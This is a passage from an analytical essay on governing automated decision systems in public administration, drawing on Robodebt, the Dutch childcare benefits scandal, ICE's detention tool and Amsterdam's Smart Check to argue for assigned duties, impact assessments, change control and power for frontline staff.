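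For people to have a real choice about whether the tool is used in their case, the deadline for a decision must be the same either way. If the office misses that deadline, it should provide care until it decides. Caseworkers also shouldn't treat a refusal as a sign that someone has something to hide. Allowing people to refuse need not add much work. If 500 people a month refuse in the office with 10,000 cases, deciding their cases without the tool takes about 83 extra hours, which is less than one reviewer's time.

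## Governing the system around the reviewer

A successful appeal corrects only the decision appealed. During Robodebt, the Australian scheme that turned averaged tax data into welfare debts, an appeals tribunal set aside some debts because an average alone couldn't prove that anyone owed money. The human services department, which ran the scheme, resolved those cases with other evidence but kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so few other people with such debts could have known about them.

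A reviewer is poorly placed to correct the system. Reviewers who carefully apply an unlawful rule still produce unlawful decisions. They can't add the cases missing from a biased selection, and they may never hear that a manager changed a setting. Only people with authority over the whole system can fix these problems.

### How an average became a debt

Australian law ties benefits to what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have no income. Averaging instead counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight against the worker in the earlier example, who had lost the job halfway through the year. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight (the real rules were more complicated). Averaging would then have cut the worker's benefit by A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights on benefits, that adds up to a debt of A$5,850, plus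 a 10% penalty, although the worker owed nothing.

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch only started an investigation. Compliance officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, explains in its overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that under Robodebt the tax figure counted as proof of a debt unless the person disproved it, sometimes for work done five years earlier. If no acceptable answer came, the software applied the average. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files it used to review in a year.

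The agency wanted people to respond online, so it deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. Its pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averages.

The Royal Commission concluded that removing human intervention was a key factor in the harm, as Information Age reported. The old compliance officers would have caught many of the false debts. In 2017 Alan Tudge, then the responsible minister, put a person back into the process by introducing a manual step before the system could calculate a debt from an average, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). But the system still used averages, and people still had to disprove their debts, so an officer who carried out this step perfectly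 would still have let through debts that had no basis in law.

### Savings targets and ignored legal advice

The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from Robodebt, and they depended on staff doing almost no work on each case.

In late 2014, lawyers in the social services department, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper sent to ministers in February 2015 said the law would need changing. A few weeks later, the proposal for cabinet said no new law was required. It didn't mention averaging, and claimed that the way the department assessed income would stay the same.

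By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had begun an inquiry. The social services department obtained a second opinion from one of its own lawyers, who now supported averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why the two differed. In a report that April, the Ombudsman accepted that the system was lawful, and ministers quoted the report against critics for the next two years. An outside law firm concluded in August 2018 that averaging was not allowed, but its draft advice was never finalized.

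Two people's court cases finally forced the government to act. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averages alone could not establish a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on them. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

The usual recommendation of more oversight misses part of the problem, because Robodebt already had a tribunal, an Ombudsman and two legal departments around it. The Ombudsman depended on the officials under investigation for evidence. An employee and a whistleblower took their concerns to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the human services department, and the Royal Commission found that she had failed to engage with them. By July 2017, Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor,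 but he did not order a comprehensive review.

Establishing who was responsible took years. The New Daily (2024) reported that the public service commissioner found 12 breaches of conduct rules by Campbell and 13 by a later head of the department. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people referred to the Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled social services officials while they prepared the cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the scheme's development and later became prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution, because a criminal court could not have heard the key admissions.

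### What Australia had changed by 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address points at which someone could have stopped the scheme. It recommended that proposals to cabinet state whether they need a change in the law and include the legal advice, and that important tribunal rulings reach senior officials and be available to the public. In two recommendations on automation in general, it called for a consistent law on automated decisions, with a clear route to review and rules that outside experts can inspect, and for a body with the power to audit such systems.

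The government accepted 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Services Australia, which replaced the human services department, had carried out 25 of its 26 recommendations within a year of the government's response, according to the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*. A new tribunal opened in October 2024. Its members must report systemic problems they notice, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. This should make a run of similar rulings harder to ignore.

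The general law on automation has taken longer. In 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. That September an independent MP introduced a bill to put both recommendations into law. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* noted that the government had still not committed to safeguards.

Australia repeated the Arkansas arrangement in care for older people. Since November 2025, assessors have had to enter each person's information into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets the level of support. iTnews reported that assessors couldn't override the tool, and that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were put in a lower category. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, though that figure doesn't show how often the tool was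 wrong. Preventing overrides was a choice made after the Royal Commission had reported. At the time of the iTnews report, the Senate had passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, but the lower house had not yet passed it.

*Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that a disability support bill passed in August 2026 amid a dispute over automation. As introduced, the bill would have let computers make decisions involving discretion or evaluation. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms protect individuals' rights better and might help against systemic harm, though this is untested. He also argues that they do little about the more powerful structural causes. The care and disability tools support that assessment. Australia has made faster progress on ways to challenge a bad system than on ways to prevent one.

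### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt applied a bad rule to almost everyone whose income records didn't match. In the Netherlands, software helped choose who would face a harsh rule, and officials made the rule's effects worse.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was Dutch. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They could look for mistakes in the file but couldn't tell whether it had been selected fairly.

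The authority also treated the benefit as all or nothing. If a family received €10,000 for childcare and couldn't prove that it had paid the last €500 of its own share, the authority could reclaim the whole €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. In 2017 one of the authority's own lawyers warned that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but the authority didn't act on the advice. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

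These failures made each other worse. Under a milder rule, a family selected unfairly would have faced some paperwork and a €500 bill. Fixing the algorithm alone would have left much of the scandal intact, because the same rule would still have ruined families, though a different mix of them, and because some cases did not start with the model. A fraud team also investigated all the parents who used certain childminding agencies.

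### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

Sometimes a system is defensible until someone changes it. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment when it arrests people it may deport. The tool assesses whether someone is dangerous or likely to disappear. It used to recommend detention or release, and an officer then decided. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the tool the year before so that it could no longer recommend release.

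The New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued ICE, calculated that ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people it considered low risk between 2013 and mid-2017, and about 3% over roughly the next two years. The software doesn't account for the whole drop, because the Trump administration had also ordered more detention. Officers' formal power to choose release had not changed, but an officer who joined in 2018 might not have known that the tool had once recommended it.

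Running a few hundred old cases through the tool before and after every alteration would have exposed the change. If the old version recommends release in 40 of 100 cases and the new version in none, nobody can call the alteration routine maintenance. A senior official should then have to approve it as a change of policy and publish it. A new threshold, a different data source, or a shorter time limit for reviewers should require the same approval and publication.

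Language models make this harder because their results can change even when the office changes nothing. Yorke ran an unchanged set-up five times on the same 1,200 parliamentary questions, and about 65 of them received a different label at least once. Yorke had also called the model by its general name instead of a dated version, so the comparison with runs from five months earlier couldn't separate the effect of a different prompt from changes over time. An office that buys access to a model this way may be unable to say which version it used when it cut someone's care.

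### Duties that belong to someone

Each of these failures could continue because responsibility for it was divided or unassigned. The table shows how a public body could assign the main duties. Making one named person responsible for each duty matters more than that person's title.

| Duty | Owner | What the owner must be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the results | One senior official, named in public | Current error rates and a reasoned decision to continue |
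| Confirm the legal basis | The chief lawyer | A final, signed opinion attached to the proposal |
| Assess the impact before use | The head of the service | A published assessment with test results |
| Secure logs and access for testing | The head of purchasing | Contract terms that the office has tried out |
| Control changes | The official who answers for results | Results on the same cases before and after |
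| Keep the public register current | The information officer | An entry that matches the version in use |
| Audit the system | A body outside the department | A report based on data it obtained itself |
| Report incidents | The head of complaints and appeals | A log that connects similar errors |
| Stop the system | The manager on duty | A record of the last rehearsal |

The first official, who is held responsible for bad results, also needs control of the budget, because the remedy may be to hire more reviewers.

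The EU's AI Act provides a model for impact assessments. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected and harmed, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the result to a regulator. The EU has postponed this duty, along with the Act's other duties for these systems, to December 2027.

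An office can comply with Article 27 by describing its human oversight, without showing that the oversight works, and the regulator doesn't have to approve the assessment. Article 27 probably wouldn't have applied to Robodebt, for the same reason as the Arkansas flowchart. The GDPR's older data protection impact assessment is less detailed on these points but would cover a scheme like Robodebt. A public body should assess any system that affects someone's care, income or liberty, whatever the technology.

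The terms of purchase determine what an office can find out later. Arkansas learned during a trial that its vendor had installed a version that omitted diabetes, and Idaho bought an assessment that participants could not copy. A contract should give the office the inputs, outputs and version number for every case, and let it keep them after the contract ends. It should also allow the office and its auditors to run their own test cases, require notice before the vendor changes anything, and permit disclosure to the people assessed. Even careful researchers can lose records, as happened when someone deleted the cloud environment that held the raw outputs from Yorke's first experiment.

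Yorke also examined 37 British and European policy documents. The British ones mostly expect public bodies to check their own use, while the European ones put substantial testing duties on the provider. Both sets leave open important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. The buyer should settle those choices before signing, because afterwards the vendor has good reason to prefer the measure on which its product does best.

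Public registers let outsiders find out that a system exists, but only if agencies fill them in. Australia relies instead on agencies to disclose their systems on their own websites, and few do. The information regulator checked 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. According to iTnews, only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it. The AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of listed high-risk systems, but the entries for policing and migration will not be public. A public register that omitted the detention tool would leave out one of the systems that most needs scrutiny.

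An auditor should be able to take data directly from the system and speak to staff without their managers, as the Ombudsman's experience with Robodebt showed. Incident reports are also useful because a fault often looks like bad luck until someone connects the cases. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, including breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days. An office can set a lower threshold for itself. If two appeals succeed because of the same fault, the office should treat them as one incident and search for everyone else the fault affected.

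The last duty is to be able to stop the system. An office has to know that it can manage afterwards, so it should work without the system for a day or two each year. Whoever wants to restart a system should have to show that the fault that stopped it has gone. The human services department paused its online system in January 2017 to fix practical problems, then resumed averaging in August. According to The New Daily, the public service commissioner's inquiry found that by that August Campbell knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate.

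### Green's test before adoption

Most of these duties apply once an agency has decided to use a system. Green would make it much harder to adopt one in high-stakes areas. An agency would first have to write a report justifying the use of an algorithm and providing evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could not use the system until the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved the report.

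The justification begins by ruling out uses that should be banned however accurate the system or good the oversight. For other uses, it depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the task and is open to scrutiny, and the standard is higher when mistakes do more harm. Where a decision needs little discretion, a trustworthy algorithm can do most of the deciding. Where the decision needs discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. Where only one of these is true, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

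Under this scheme, software could reasonably calculate a welfare debt from actual payslips, since that requires little discretion. Calculating it from averaged income would fail the test of trustworthiness. The Arkansas table of hours would be harder to classify, because a flowchart can sort people consistently and still make no allowance for a need nobody anticipated.

Green proposes testing the oversight in two steps. Members of the public first use the algorithm in quick experiments, which reveal basic problems and let the designers try out remedies. Practitioners then use it in a laboratory, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if their decisions improve. Monitoring continues afterwards, because people's responses can change.

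As an example of public approval, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's consent before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments, and explain how the final version responds to them. Courts can enforce such a procedure, as the Arkansas ruling on inadequate public notice showed.

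### Cost, delay and thin evidence

A small council can't run a series of experiments for every tool. Green proposes limiting the requirement to high-stakes uses and starting with cheap online tests. That helps, but practitioners' time is expensive, and a council with 300 care decisions a year has few reviewers to study. Councils that buy the same tool could share the experiments and then test their own reviewers with seeded cases. If even that costs more than the tool would save, the council has a financial reason not to use it.

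Delay is a more serious objection when a system would prevent harm. In the Colorado trial, access to a risk score was associated with about four fewer injury admissions per 100 children. If the effect is real, a year's delay in a county that handles 1,000 such children would mean about 40 more admissions. But nobody knew that before the trial, and a score that increased admissions would have looked just as promising. An agency can shorten the wait by going from laboratory tests to a limited trial like Colorado's, without adopting the system everywhere.

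The evidence from such tests may also be too weak to justify a decision. The earlier studies of online workers and law students were poor guides to what judges or court staff would do, and Green accepts that experiments with the public reveal only some of how experts behave. Failure in a laboratory is still more informative than success. If practitioners can't find wrong outputs when they have plenty of time and know that researchers are watching, they are unlikely to find them when they are busy at work. If they can, the agency has reason to run a trial, but not yet to rely on these reviewers.

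Approval by a majority can't replace legal protection for the minority on whom a system will be used, even if the public has more evidence. Robodebt came from an elected government that wanted to look tough on welfare, and many voters might have approved it. An open report would at least have had to mention averaging, which the cabinet proposal concealed, and that could have prompted a legal challenge in 2015 instead of 2019.

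### Giving staff and affected people real power

Frontline staff and recipients noticed Robodebt's faults long before the government admitted them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that the government consult both groups when designing new programmes and give staff better ways to provide feedback. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't require managers to act on what they hear.

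Staff and recipients have power over a system if they can force or delay a decision about it. Before adoption, their representatives could see the test results and draft rules, and would have money to hire their own expert. The responsible official would have to answer their objections in writing before approving the system. Once it is running, three reviewers who independently report the same fault could pause its use in cases of that kind. The pause would last ten working days unless the outside auditor extended it, so that a mistaken alarm wouldn't block a useful tool for months. Recipients would keep their existing care or payments during the pause. This goes further than the protections for individual reviewers described earlier because it lets staff act on a recurring fault.

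Representatives also have limits. A panel of recipients is unlikely to include anyone with advanced dementia, and a union may care about jobs as well as accuracy. Panels should therefore supplement independent testing. Members also need to be paid, or only people who can afford to volunteer will serve.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do most of this properly. The city hoped its Smart Check model would identify welfare applications that deserved a closer look, so that it could investigate fewer people and choose them more fairly. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw followed the project and published a joint investigation in 2025.

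The city chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, left out factors such as nationality and gender, and tested for bias anyway. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reweighted the past cases the model learned from, and the gap shrank. But in a 2023 pilot on about 1,600 real applications, Dutch nationals and women were more likely to be wrongly flagged instead. The pilot also did not show that the model would lead to fewer or better-chosen investigations, and the city ended the project that November.

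Only the live pilot revealed that a test on old data had given a misleadingly good result. The city could stop easily because it had limited the pilot and still had caseworkers who could do the job. It had also decided beforehand what the model was supposed to achieve, so the model's supporters couldn't easily switch to justifying it by some other benefit.

The role of welfare recipients is less reassuring. A council of recipients and advocates opposed Smart Check from early on, partly because it treated applicants as suspects. The city listened but went ahead with the pilot, so the council had influence but no veto. The pilot couldn't settle the council's objection, which would have been just as strong if the model had turned out to be accurate and unbiased.

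After the pilot, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. They may be biased too, and the city could find out by applying the same tests to their choices.
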